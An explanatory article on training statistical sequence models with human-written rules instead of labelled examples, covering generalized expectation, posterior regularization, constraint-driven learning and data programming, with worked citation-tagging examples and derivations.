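# Training models with human rules instead of labelled examples: generalized expectation, posterior regularization, constraint-driven learning and data programming

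## What it means to train a model with rules

Training a model with rules means fitting it to general statements about a task, either in place of worked examples or alongside them. For example, someone who wants a program to read bibliographic references can label thousands of them by hand, or write down a few facts that hold for nearly all of them, such as that a reference starts with its author or editor. Writing the facts takes far less time, but the standard procedures for fitting a statistical model accept only examples. Four families of methods make it possible to train on general facts as well: generalized expectation, posterior regularization, constraint-driven learning and data programming.

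### One reference, thirteen fields

In 1994 Lars Ole Andersen finished a PhD thesis in Copenhagen on the C programming language. A reference to it runs to 26 tokens, counting each punctuation mark as a token. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007), in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, used this reference to show what a single rule can do. Their task was to assign every token to one of 13 fields, among them author, title, date and location. They trained a hidden Markov model, a simple sequence model explained below, on 30 labelled samples. It split the reference like this:

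| Field | Correct labelling | The model's labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Lars Ole Andersen . | Lars Ole Andersen . Program analysis and |
| Title | Program analysis and specialization for the C programming language . | specialization for the |
| Editor | (none) | C |
| Book title | (none) | programming language |
| Technical report | PhD thesis , | . PhD thesis , |
| Institution | DIKU , University of Copenhagen , | DIKU , University of Copenhagen , May |
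| Date | May 1994 . | 1994 . |

The model mislabelled eight of the 26 tokens. It put the fields in a believable order, but four of the six field boundaries fell between two ordinary words, where a reference almost never changes field. Chang and colleagues then added the rule that fields change only at punctuation marks, and the model produced the correct labelling with the same parameters.

The dataset for this task contains 500 references that people labelled with their correct fields, and 5,000 unlabelled references, with only the text, gathered from papers on the internet. This imbalance is typical because text is easy to collect but slow to label by hand. Semi-supervised learning means fitting a model to a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one together.

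### Scoring a chain of tags

The answer to the citation task is a structured output, meaning one made of several linked decisions. If "Program" belongs to the title, "analysis" very probably does too. A probabilistic model therefore assigns a probability to each complete tagging $y$ of the reference, given its tokens $x$. This distribution, $p(y \mid x)$, is called the posterior. With 13 fields and 26 tokens there are $13^{26}$ taggings, about $9 \times 10^{28}$, which is too many to score one at a time. Sequence models avoid scoring each one by assuming that tags depend very little on distant parts of the reference.

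The hidden Markov model (HMM) makes two such assumptions, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, set out in their textbook's treatment. Each tag depends only on the tag before it, and each word depends only on its own tag. The probability of tokens and tags together is then a product of small factors:

$$p(x,y) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{i-1})\, p(x_i \mid y_i)$$

Fitting these factors to labelled data means counting. For instance, the estimate of $p(\text{title} \mid \text{author})$ is the fraction of author tokens followed immediately by a title token.

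This example chain is small enough to work out by hand. It has three tokens, "Andersen", the full stop and "Program", and two possible tags, A for author and T for title. The correct tagging is AAT, because the full stop closes the author field. In this invented model, the first tag is A with probability 0.8 and T with 0.2. After an A, the next tag is A with probability 0.7 and T with 0.3; after a T, it is T with 0.9 and A with 0.1. The tag A produces the three tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and T produces them with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The score of AAT is then $(0.8 \times 0.4)(0.7 \times 0.5)(0.3 \times 0.4) = 0.01344$. All eight taggings are listed below, and the last column applies the punctuation rule in the form "a new field begins only directly after a punctuation mark".

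| Tagging | Joint probability | Posterior | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00784 | 18.4% | yes |
| AAT | 0.01344 | 31.6% | yes |
| ATA | 0.00048 | 1.1% | no |
| ATT | 0.01728 | 40.6% | no |
| TAA | 0.00007 | 0.2% | no |
| TAT | 0.00012 | 0.3% | no |
| TTA | 0.00009 | 0.2% | yes |
| TTT | 0.00324 | 7.6% | yes |
| Total | 0.04256 | 100% | |

The toy model makes the same kind of mistake as the real one. It ranks ATT first, which starts the title one token too early, and the correct AAT second. Removing the taggings that break the rule moves AAT to first place.

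Dynamic programming computes the total without listing the taggings. It keeps one running sum per tag at each position. After the first token the sums are $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ for A and $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ for T. Two chains reach A at the full stop, and they add up to $(0.32 \times 0.7 + 0.02 \times 0.1) \times 0.5 = 0.113$; the same calculation for T gives 0.057. The third token's sums depend only on those two numbers, because how a chain reached its second tag doesn't affect what follows. They are 0.00848 for A and 0.03408 for T, which add up to 0.04256, as in the table.

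This is the forward algorithm. Its running time grows with the length of the chain times the square of the number of tags. For the Andersen reference, that is $26 \times 13^2$, or about 4,400 small steps. Keeping the largest term at each point instead of the sum gives the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best tagging. A second sweep from right to left, combined with the first, gives the probability of every tag at every position.

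Conditional random fields (CRFs), which Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, in *Conditional Random Fields*, introduced in 2001, keep the chain and drop the attempt to model the words. A CRF defines the posterior directly:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \exp\Big(\sum_k \theta_k f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Each model feature $f_k$ has weight $\theta_k$ and is a sum of terms that depend on one tag, or on two adjacent tags, along with any part of the input. The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and the same left-to-right sweep computes it. Because its features can depend on the input, a CRF can express the punctuation rule with a feature for "the field changes here and the previous token is not punctuation". No setting of an HMM's parameters can express the rule, because an HMM has one probability for moving from author to title, whatever the word at that point.

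Other rules fit neither model. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, give the example of requiring at least one verb in every sentence. Building that rule into the model would make each position depend on whether a verb occurs at any other position, so the model would no longer link only neighbours. In the citation task, the rule that each field appears at most once has the same effect. The running sums would have to track which fields a chain has already used, which would increase the number of possible states at each position from 13 to as many as $13 \times 2^{12}$, or 53,248. Much of what follows depends on whether a piece of knowledge is decomposable, meaning that it splits into parts as small as the model's own.

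### Averages, and distances between distributions

The verb rule is much easier to handle as a statement about an average. The expectation of a quantity under a distribution is its average over all outputs, each weighted by its probability. In the toy chain, the number of title tags is 0 for AAA, 1 for AAT, 2 for ATT and so on, and weighting these counts by the posterior gives an expectation of 1.38. A requirement on an expectation is weaker than the same requirement on every output, because a model can average one verb per sentence and still give some probability to taggings with none.

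Several of the methods also need a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is zero when $q$ and $p$ are equal and positive otherwise. Let $p$ be the posterior in the table, and let $q$ keep only the four taggings that obey the rule, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Those four hold 57.8% of the probability under $p$, so rescaling multiplies each probability by 1.73, and the divergence is $\log 1.73$, about 0.55. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, is infinite here because $p$ gives some probability to taggings that $q$ excludes.

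### Learning from text without labels

When the tags are visible, the model's parameters can be estimated by counting. For unlabelled text, the usual procedure is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current model to compute a posterior over taggings for each unlabelled input. The M-step re-estimates the parameters as if those taggings were data, weighting each one by its probability. Ganchev and colleagues describe the E-step as picking the distribution $q$ over hidden tags that is closest to the model's posterior in KL divergence. The M-step then picks the parameters under which the text, together with tags drawn from $q$, is most probable on average. If $q$ is unrestricted, the closest choice is the posterior itself. A rule can be imposed by limiting which $q$ the E-step may choose.

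This procedure is called soft EM. Hard EM keeps only the best tagging and treats it as certain. In the toy chain, soft EM counts the full stop after "Andersen" as about half author and half title, because the posterior splits almost evenly there. Hard EM adds a whole count to the title field, because ATT is the best tagging, and this makes the model slightly more likely to repeat the error in the next round. If the E-step can choose only taggings that obey the punctuation rule, hard EM picks AAT and correctly adds the count to the author field.

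Neither form of EM always helps. Merialdo (1994), in *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model*, trained part-of-speech taggers on varying amounts of hand-tagged text and then ran EM on about a million words with the tags removed. With 100 tagged sentences to start from, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 93.1% in three rounds and then began to fall. With the full set of about 40,000, it fell from 97.0% to 95.2% over ten rounds, starting with the first. Nigam, McCallum and colleagues (1999), in *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM*, found the same pattern when they sorted university web pages into four types with the help of 2,500 unlabelled pages. EM raised accuracy from 40% to 55% with four labelled pages and lowered it from 81% to 79% with 240. On the citation task, Chang and colleagues report that hard EM cut the accuracy of a model trained on 300 labelled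 references from 86.1% to 80.7%.

In all these cases, each round of soft EM is guaranteed to make the text at least as probable under the model as before. But the model's hidden states can still drift away from the categories a person had in mind. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo proved a theorem about this in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks* (2003). As the data grow, the fitted parameters approach the maximum of a weighted average of two objectives, one for predicting inputs and labels together and one for predicting inputs alone, with weights equal to the shares of labelled and unlabelled examples. If the model's assumptions are true, both objectives have the same maximum and unlabelled data can only help. Otherwise the maxima can differ, and a large pool of unlabelled data moves the parameters towards the maximum of the objective that ignores labels.

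No HMM is a true account of how people write references, so the second case is the normal one. Nigam and colleagues partly solved the problem by giving the unlabelled pages less weight. With 240 labelled pages, cutting the unlabelled pages' share of the total weight from 91% to 5% brought accuracy to 82%. This protects the model mostly by ignoring the extra data. In *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, Mann and McCallum (2010) reviewed many similar disappointing results from EM and rival techniques, and concluded that making better use of unlabelled text required some further information from a person.

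### Four ways to supply the missing knowledge

Three of the four families date from 2007. Mann and McCallum introduced generalized expectation under the name "expectation regularization". It fits a model so that its average predictions on unlabelled data match figures a person supplies. Chang and colleagues published constraint-driven learning, a relative of hard EM that penalizes broken rules when it relabels the unlabelled pool. João Graça, Kuzman Ganchev and Ben Taskar presented the first version of posterior regularization, which restricts $q$ in the E-step. In 2010, Ganchev and colleagues published a fuller account and showed that all three methods approximate a single Bayesian formulation, which Liang and colleagues had proposed in 2009.

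Ratner, De Sa and colleagues later proposed *Data Programming* (2016) as a way to replace the hand-labelled training sets that deep learning had made so valuable. Users write labelling functions, small programs that each assign a label to some inputs and abstain on the rest. A statistical model then estimates each function's accuracy without seeing the true labels, and combines the functions' outputs into training data for an ordinary classifier.

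### Rules in training and rules at prediction time

In the Andersen example, the rule acted at prediction time. It excluded some taggings but left the model's parameters unchanged. A program that uses a rule this way has to apply it to every new reference, and without the rule it makes its old mistakes again. A rule that acts during training changes the tags that unlabelled references receive, which in turn changes the parameters, so the finished model can run without the rule.

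Some knowledge can be used only in training. Ganchev and colleagues, for example, trained a parser for one language using an English parser and a collection of translated sentences. New sentences come without an English translation, so this knowledge can't be used at prediction time. They also used constraints on a whole collection of text, which have no obvious meaning for a single sentence.

A model trained with a rule may still break it. An HMM cannot represent the punctuation rule, so training can at most find parameters whose predictions break it less often. If the rule is still available at prediction time, it makes sense to enforce it then too. Chang and colleagues generally got their best accuracy on the citation task by doing both, and enforcement at prediction time mattered more as the amount of labelled data grew.

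## Writing the knowledge down in a form a learner can use

A training algorithm can't use the sentence "a reference starts with its author" as it stands. Someone has to turn it into a function that a computer can evaluate, together with a value that the function should reach. The function is a constraint feature, $\phi(x,y)$. It takes an input and a candidate output and returns a number, such as the count of verbs in a tagging. With a target value $b$, it forms an expectation constraint:

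$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_j \phi(x_j,y_j)\Big] \ge b$$

Here $q$ is a distribution over outputs, and the sum runs over a chosen set of inputs, which may be a whole collection or a single sentence. The sign can also be $\le$ or $=$.

Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009), in *Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families*, fitted many kinds of knowledge into this pattern. Their main example is labelling each word in Craigslist rental advertisements with the kind of information it gives, such as size, address or availability. Some target values come from real counts, such as a census, and others from a person's estimate of what a count would show.

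### Facts about a whole collection

A label proportion is a fact such as "30% of these emails are spam". Its constraint feature is $\mathbf{1}[y=\text{spam}]$, which equals 1 when the output is spam and 0 otherwise. Over 1,000 emails, the feature's expected sum should be 300.

Someone who doesn't know the proportions may still know which label is the most common. If $b^*$ is at least as common as $b$, then $\mathbf{1}[y=b^*]-\mathbf{1}[y=b]$ sums to at least 0 over the collection. One such constraint for each other label expresses this knowledge without any percentages.

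Labelled words connect part of the input to a label. In the rental advertisements, the word "bedroom" has the label "size" at least 90% of the time, which gives the constraint feature

$$\phi(x,y)=\sum_i \mathbf{1}[x_i=\text{bedroom},\ y_i=\text{size}]$$

If "bedroom" occurs 200 times in the collection, the target is at least 180. The same kind of constraint works for whole documents. In *Generalized Expectation Criteria*, McCallum, Mann and Druck (2007) give the example that at least 70% of documents containing "ice" are about ice hockey rather than baseball. In *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, Druck, Mann and McCallum doubted that people could supply accurate percentages, so they asked only which class a word indicates. They gave that class 90% and divided the other 10% equally among the remaining classes.

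A feature such as "the word ends in '-room'" can be used as a constraint feature or a model feature. A constraint feature comes with a target for which label those words should usually get, while a model feature only leads the model to label them similarly. A person can therefore state a target for "bedroom" alone, and the model feature will carry some of that information over to "bathroom". Liang and colleagues recommend making constraint features narrower than model features, because narrow facts are easier to measure and broad features generalize better.

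### Facts about a single output

An ordinary label can be written the same way, using a feature that is 1 if a particular input has a particular label, and a target of 1. So can a partial label, such as one that marks "1994" as a date in the Andersen reference and leaves the other 25 tokens unlabelled.

Other facts limit what a single output may contain. For the verb rule, the feature counts verbs and the target is at least 1. When Ganchev and colleagues match the words of a sentence with those of its translation, they count how many words in the translation are linked to each word in the original and allow at most 1.

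A logical rule is either true or false of an output. Chang and colleagues' 2007 list of rules for citations includes "quotations can appear only in titles" and "the words *pp.* and *pages* belong to the page field". The simplest constraint feature for such a rule is 1 if the output breaks it and 0 if not, with a target of 0. But correct outputs sometimes break a rule. For example, some advertisements change field without a punctuation mark, which breaks the rule that fields change only at punctuation. After one such violation, a yes-or-no feature stays at 1 however many more follow, so it does not discourage them. Chang and colleagues therefore count violations, adding one for each token whose label breaks the rule given the labels before it.

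### Votes and scores

A labelling function might return "spam" for any email that contains "free prize" and abstain on the rest. To fit this function into the pattern above, let the constraint feature be 1 when the true label agrees with the function's vote. The expected share of agreements is then the function's accuracy. In data programming, the person doesn't have to supply this accuracy, because it is estimated by the label model, the statistical model that combines the votes.

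Some knowledge exists only as a score for a finished output. In *Search-Guided, Lightly-Supervised Training of Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, Rooshenas, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a model to write a short drawing program that reproduces a given picture. The score measures how much the program's drawing overlaps with the original. For tagging citations, they combined about 50 rules into one score for a complete tagging.

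The table shows which families accept each form.

| Form of knowledge | Constraint feature | Target | Families that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label proportions | Number of outputs with a given label | Known share of the collection | Generalized expectation, posterior regularization |
| Preference between labels | Count of one label minus count of another | At least 0 | Generalized expectation, posterior regularization |
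| Labelled words | Number of times "bedroom" has the label "size" | At least 90% of its occurrences | Generalized expectation, posterior regularization; the other two without the percentage |
| Partial labels | Whether a given token has a given label | 1 | Generalized expectation, posterior regularization, constraint-driven learning |
| Limits on one output | Number of verbs | At least 1 | Generalized expectation and posterior regularization on average; constraint-driven learning on each output |
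| Logical rules | Number of violations | 0 | Constraint-driven learning; generalized expectation and posterior regularization if the count splits into small parts |
| Programs that vote | Whether the label agrees with the vote | Estimated by the label model | Data programming |
| Score for a finished output | The score | As high as possible | None directly |

Label proportions don't fit naturally into constraint-driven learning because each of its rules applies to one input and its output. Labelling functions have the same limitation, since each call takes one input. Generalized expectation can handle limits on single outputs. Mann and McCallum list this among its uses, though their own experiments set targets for whole collections.

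Rooshenas and colleagues argue that generalized expectation, posterior regularization and constraint-driven learning can't learn from a black-box score, and they built a separate search-based method for that purpose. Data programming doesn't suit such a score either, because a labelling function proposes a label for an input, while a score can be computed only once there is a candidate output.

### When a constraint feature splits

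A constraint feature is decomposable if it is a sum over small parts of the output:

$$\phi(x,y)=\sum_c \phi_c(x,y_c)$$

In a sequence model, a part $y_c$ is a single tag or a pair of adjacent tags, and each term may also depend on any of the input, as in a CRF.

Ganchev and colleagues proved that if the model and the constraint features split over the same parts, the constrained distribution does too. The argument is short. For a constraint of the form "at most $b$", the distribution closest to the posterior in KL divergence is

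$$q(y)\ \propto\ p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(x,y)}$$

where the algorithm chooses the weight $\lambda\ge 0$ so that the average meets the target. The posterior is a product of factors $\psi_c(x,y_c)$, one for each part. Since $\phi$ is a sum, its exponential is also a product over parts, which gives

$$q(y)\ \propto\ \prod_c \psi_c(x,y_c)\,e^{-\lambda\phi_c(x,y_c)}$$

Each old factor has been multiplied by a number that depends on the same tags, so the forward algorithm still works and takes the same amount of computation per run.

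The toy chain "Andersen", full stop, "Program" shows the effect. Let $\phi$ count field changes that come directly after a token other than punctuation. Such a change can only occur between "Andersen" and the full stop, and taggings with a change there have 42.2% of the posterior probability. To reduce this to a target of at most 0.1, we can multiply the probability of each of those taggings by 0.152 and renormalize. The correct tagging, AAT, rises from 31.6% to 49.2%, and ATT, previously the most probable, falls from 40.6% to 9.6%. No HMM could represent this distribution, but $q$ only has to be a chain.

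Decomposability also helps generalized expectation, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The forward and backward sweeps already give the probability of each tag and each adjacent pair of tags, so adding up the relevant probabilities gives the expected value of $\phi$.

Whether a feature is small enough depends on the model. A count of three-field sequences such as "author, title, date" splits into triples, which are larger than the parts of an ordinary chain. McCallum and colleagues allow such features, but training then needs an inference algorithm that handles the model's parts and the constraint's parts together. With 13 fields, handling triples takes $13^3=2{,}197$ steps per token instead of $13^2=169$.

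### Three rules put to the test

"Every sentence has at least one verb" sounds like a fact about the whole sentence, because no single word can confirm that a verb is missing. As a count it splits completely:

$$\phi(x,y)=\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i=\text{verb}]$$

Raising the expected count to 1 means multiplying the model's factor for "verb" by the same number at every position in the sentence.

Liang and colleagues restate "each field forms one block", which also seems to need a memory of the whole sequence, as a rule allowing at most one transition into each label. A transition involves two adjacent tags, so the count splits into parts that the chain already has. In the toy chain, TAT contains two title blocks but only one transition into T, because the first block begins with the sequence. Counting the start of the sequence as a transition fixes this.

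The rule "the output program draws this picture" can't be split into parts. In the task of Rooshenas and colleagues, a program has five slots, and each slot holds one of 396 shapes or one of three operations that combine shapes. What a circle contributes to the drawing depends on the operation applied to it and on what the other shapes cover. Many sequences aren't valid programs and score zero. The score therefore has to be computed from the entire program, not as a sum of separate contributions from the slots.

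Restating the picture rule as an average doesn't make it easier to compute. The expected score is well defined, but computing it exactly means summing over $399^5$ programs, about ten trillion, for each picture. Restating the verb and block rules this way helped because their counts split into separate parts.

The citation score is less clear-cut. Some of its 50 rules might well split if the learner received them separately, but that structure is lost when a program returns only their total.

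### What an average leaves open

An expectation constraint is weaker than the rule behind it, so it can have no effect even when the model breaks the rule. Suppose every reference must contain a title. In the toy chain, the expected number of title tags is already 1.38, so a target of at least 1 changes nothing. The model still gives 18.4% of its probability to AAA, which has no title, but taggings with two or three title tags keep the average above 1.

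Mann and McCallum describe a worse problem with label proportions. Suppose three classes should make up 50%, 35% and 15% of a collection. A model can match these figures by giving every input a 50% chance of the first class, 35% of the second and 15% of the third. The averages are then exactly right, but the first class is the most probable label for every input. Mann and McCallum avoid this by sharpening the model's predictions before averaging them.

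Enforcing a rule exactly can make inference much slower. To guarantee that a sentence contains a verb, a sequence model can double its states by keeping two copies of each tag, one for "a verb has occurred" and one for "no verb yet", and reject any tagging that ends in a "no verb yet" state. Stopping citation fields from appearing twice takes twelve such two-way distinctions, which multiply the number of states by 4,096. The forward algorithm then needs about 18 million steps for the Andersen reference instead of 4,400. Twelve decomposable expectation constraints would leave the chain unchanged and add twelve weights to tune.

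The gap is wider still in word alignment. Ganchev and colleagues report that, in a French–English collection, 98% of the links annotators marked as certain are one-to-one. Summing over all one-to-one alignments is #P-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in time that grows only as a power of the sentence length. Requiring each source word to have at most one link on average needs just one count per word.

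Constraint-driven learning keeps the rules exact and approximates the search instead. Chang and colleagues used beam search, which builds a tagging from left to right and keeps only a limited number of the best partial taggings at each token. The search can therefore return a tagging that satisfies every rule but isn't the best one that does.

### Four checks before training

1. **Can any distribution meet all the constraints?** Ganchev and colleagues assume that at least one can. Their own example, which asks for a verb and a noun in every sentence, fails on the one-word sentence "Stop". The expected numbers of verbs and nouns there add up to at most 1, while the targets add up to 2. The remedy is slack, which permits violations up to a fixed size or charges a penalty for them. They suggest the penalty when there are many constraints, because it is then hard to choose limits that are certain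 to be compatible.

2. **How exact is the stated number?** It often doesn't have to be very exact. Mann and McCallum trained a model to find names in text, where one class makes up 84% of the data. Accuracy fell only slightly when they gave its share as 61%. On citations, the figures mattered more. With one labelled reference, the true field proportions raised accuracy from 24.9% to 37.3%, but proportions estimated from that single reference raised it only to 25.5%. Rules without a percentage need the same check, since "always" is also a number. On the advertisements, Chang and colleagues got 76.3% without rules, 78.7% when they made the rules unbreakable and 80.6% when they charged a penalty for each violation.

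3. **How much of the data does the rule touch?** Druck and colleagues note that a useful word must be both frequent and a good predictor of its class. The word "the" is frequent but says nothing about the class. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2012), in *Structured learning with constrained conditional models*, tested their citation rules one at a time with five labelled references and 1,000 unlabelled ones. The punctuation rule raised accuracy from 64.6% to 71.2%, and a rule that recognizes years raised it to 66.8%. The rule that a reference starts with its author or editor made no real difference. It applies directly to only one token per reference, and five examples are probably enough to teach a model how references begin.

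4. **Can the model represent it?** Sometimes a model can learn a rule that none of its parameters expresses. The alignment models of Ganchev and colleagues have no parameter for one-to-one links. Still, training with the constraint cut the average uncertainty about a word's translation from between 2.0 and 2.6 bits to 0.6, roughly from a choice among four to six equally likely words to a choice between one and two. The citation HMM has less room to adapt. When Chang and colleagues trained it on 400 labelled references that included the test set, it still got only 95.6% of the test tokens right. Applying the rules at prediction time brought that to 99.2%.

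## Matching expected values: generalized expectation

Once a fact has a constraint feature and a target, the most direct way to train on it is to measure how far the model's average prediction lies from the target and to penalize that distance. Generalized expectation does this. In the version that Mann and McCallum tested in 2010, training maximizes

$$O(\theta)=\sum_{d}\log p(y_d\mid x_d)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,\bar p)\;-\;\sum_k\frac{\theta_k^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

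The first term is the log-probability of the correct labels on whatever labelled examples exist. In the second, $g$ is the stated distribution, such as 70% ordinary email and 30% spam, and $\bar p$ is the average of the model's predictions over $N$ unlabelled inputs:

$$\bar p(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} p(y\mid x)$$

The last term penalizes large weights, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes a mismatch. For their classifiers, Mann and McCallum set $\alpha$ to ten times the number of labelled examples, because the first term grows with that number and the KL divergence doesn't.

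McCallum and colleagues' definition allows any function that scores an expected value, not only the KL divergence. For example, the function can be a penalty that becomes zero once the value passes a minimum, which suits facts of the form "at least 90%". They also show that ordinary supervised training is a special case, in which the targets for all of the model's parts come from labelled data.

### The gradient is a covariance

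Training changes each weight $\theta_k$ a little at a time in the direction that raises the objective, so it needs the derivative of $\bar p$. In a log-linear classifier, $p(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(\sum_k\theta_k f_k(x,y))$, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial p(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_k}=p(y\mid x)\Big(f_k(x,y)-\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)f_k(x,y')\Big)$$

The bracket compares the model feature's value for label $y$ with its average over all labels. Multiplying both sides by a constraint feature $\phi(x,y)$ and summing over $y$ gives the derivative of the expected value:

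$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial\theta_k}=\mathbb{E}[\phi f_k]-\mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k]=\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,f_k)$$

This covariance is positive if $\phi$ and $f_k$ tend to be high for the same labels under the model's current predictions. For label proportions, let $\phi_y$ be 1 for label $y$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the second term, leaving out $\alpha$, is then

$$\sum_y\frac{g(y)}{\bar p(y)}\cdot\frac1N\sum_x\mathrm{Cov}_x(\phi_y,f_k)$$

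When the model predicts a label too rarely, the ratio $g(y)/\bar p(y)$ is above 1, so the update shifts the weights towards making that label more probable.

The covariance also carries information from the features a person mentions to features nobody mentioned. Druck and colleagues illustrate this with the words "puck" and "goal" in a classifier that separates hockey from baseball. Suppose ten unlabelled documents contain "puck", six of those also contain "goal", and the target says that 90% of documents with "puck" are about hockey. With all weights at zero, the model gives each document a 50% chance of hockey, so the ratios of target to model probability are 1.8 for hockey and 0.2 for baseball. The derivative is 0.40 for the weight linking "puck" to hockey and 0.24 for the weight linking "goal" to hockey, which is 60% as large because "goal" occurs in 60% of the documents.

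A word like "the", which occurs in all ten documents, also gains 0.40. A matching constraint on a baseball word cancels this gain, because "the" is just as common in the documents that contain the baseball word.

The penalty on large weights helps spread the knowledge across words. In a document with both words, a weight of 1 on each has the same effect as a weight of 2 on "puck" alone. But the sum of the squared weights is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so training tends to put weight on both words.

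### What the covariance costs in a sequence

A classifier can compute the covariance by summing over its labels. In a sequence model, $\phi$ and $f_k$ are both sums over positions, so their product has a term for every combination of positions. If $\phi$ counts title tags and $f_k$ depends on two adjacent tags, the gradient depends on the joint probability that positions $i$ and $i+1$ have certain tags and position $m$, possibly far away, has a title tag. The forward and backward sweeps give probabilities for single tags and adjacent pairs, but not for an adjacent pair together with a distant tag.

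Mann and McCallum add another sweep. For a label $\ell$, let $A_i(y_i,y_{i+1})$ be the sum of $p(y_i,y_{i+1},y_m=\ell\mid x)$ over all positions $m$ up to $i$. Each table follows from the one before:

$$A_i(y_i,y_{i+1})=\mathbf 1[y_i=\ell]\,p(y_i,y_{i+1}\mid x)+p(y_{i+1}\mid y_i,x)\sum_{y_{i-1}}A_{i-1}(y_{i-1},y_i)$$

This works because, given $y_i$, the earlier tags have no effect on $y_{i+1}$. A similar sweep in the opposite direction handles the positions after $i$. For $n$ tokens and $|s|$ labels, computing one set of tables takes $O(n|s|^2)$ time, the same as ordinary CRF training. Each label needs its own set, so the total is $O(n|s|^3)$. For the Andersen reference, the total is about 57,000 steps instead of 4,400.

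For part-of-speech tagging with 44 tags, generalized expectation would take 44 times as much computation as ordinary training. Mann and McCallum judged this too much for their tagging and name-finding experiments, so they classified each word separately.

Richer constraints take more computation. If $\phi$ also depends on adjacent pairs, the gradient combines every pair in the constraint with every pair in the model. Computing these combinations directly often squares the running time, and would take about 19 million steps for the Andersen reference.

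A later shortcut avoids much of this computation. In their 2011 tutorial *Rich Prior Knowledge in Learning for NLP*, Druck, Ganchev and Graça point out that the gradient needs only a weighted sum of covariances, which equals the covariance of a weighted sum. The program can therefore compute the expected values first, use them to set a weight for each constraint feature, and sum the weighted features into one. Combined with an efficient algorithm by Li and Eisner for this kind of calculation, the shortcut brings the running time back to $O(n|s|^2)$.

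The shortcut works only if inference uses dynamic programming and the constraint features split over the model's parts. Otherwise, the gradient has to come from sampling or an approximation. The tutorial also covers alternating projections, a related method that does not need the covariance.

The average $\bar p$ also adds computation because it covers the whole unlabelled collection. An exact update needs a pass through all of it, although mini-batches can provide an estimate.

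### Matching the target without telling inputs apart

A model can match label proportions exactly by giving every input the same probabilities. For example, if 70% of documents are about politics and 30% about sport, a model with a weight of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ on a constant feature and zero on all other features gives every document a 0.7 probability of politics. The KL divergence is then zero, but the classifier labels every document as politics.

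The matching term does not move training away from this solution. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2007), in *Reducing Annotation Effort using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, show that the term's gradient is zero whenever the average equals the target. All the ratios $g(y)/\bar p(y)$ are then 1, and the covariances cancel because the label indicators always sum to 1.

One remedy would be to count the winning labels instead of averaging probabilities. The count here would be 100% politics, which clearly misses the target. But a count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Mann and McCallum's sharpening is a smooth substitute, which divides all scores by a temperature $T$ before computing the probabilities. With $T=0.1$, this raises each probability to the tenth power and renormalizes:

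$$\frac{0.7^{10}}{0.7^{10}+0.3^{10}}\approx 0.9998$$

The average is now 0.9998 instead of 0.7, and the KL divergence rises from 0 to 1.93.

Sharpening makes the flat solution harder to reach but doesn't remove it. If every document has an original probability of 0.521, sharpening raises it to 0.7, which again meets the target. However, the documents would need almost identical scores, because sharpening turns small differences into large ones. Original probabilities of 0.45 and 0.60, for example, become 0.12 and 0.98. Labelled examples also make the flat solution harder to reach, because fitting them requires different scores for different documents.

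Mann and McCallum used $T=0.1$ only for problems with more than two classes. For binary problems they kept $T=1$, which means no sharpening, so a 70/30 problem like this one would have had no such protection.

The objective is also not convex, so training can stop at different solutions depending on where it starts. Suppose there are three emails, each with its own weight, and we know that two of them are spam. Three labellings fit this fact equally well. Suppose each solution gives its two spam emails a score of 9 and the third a score of −9, where a positive score means spam. Averaging the weights of the three solutions gives every email a score of 3, or a 95% probability of spam, which misses the target of two thirds. If the penalty were convex, the averaged weights would match the target at least as well as the three solutions do.

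Mann and McCallum started most training runs with all weights at zero, which the tutorial also recommends as a starting point that usually works well. For some sequence experiments, they instead started from a simpler classifier already trained with generalized expectation, and this gave higher accuracy.

### How much label proportions help

In their 2010 experiments, Mann and McCallum used label proportions as the only constraint, a special case they call label regularization. They tested classifiers on five datasets: newsgroup posts about real and simulated cars and aircraft, part-of-speech tags in newspaper text, names in news stories, a biomedical text task and protein structure. The datasets had 2 to 44 classes and 20,000 to 100,000 unlabelled examples. The proportions came from the true labels of all the data, so the main results show how well the method works when the proportions are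 accurate, and a person might not be able to supply accurate ones.

In the protein task, the classifier predicts which of two types of local structure a part of the protein has. The table gives accuracy in percent. Logistic regression is the log-linear classifier described above, and a support vector machine (SVM) is another standard classifier. Entropy regularization rewards confident predictions on unlabelled data.

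| Method | 2 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised SVM | not reported | 55.41 | 66.29 |
| Supervised logistic regression | 52.42 | 56.74 | 65.43 |
| Logistic regression with entropy regularization | 49.40 | 54.45 | 58.28 |
| Naive Bayes with EM | 50.79 | 57.34 | 57.60 |
| Logistic regression with label proportions | 57.08 | 58.51 | 65.44 |

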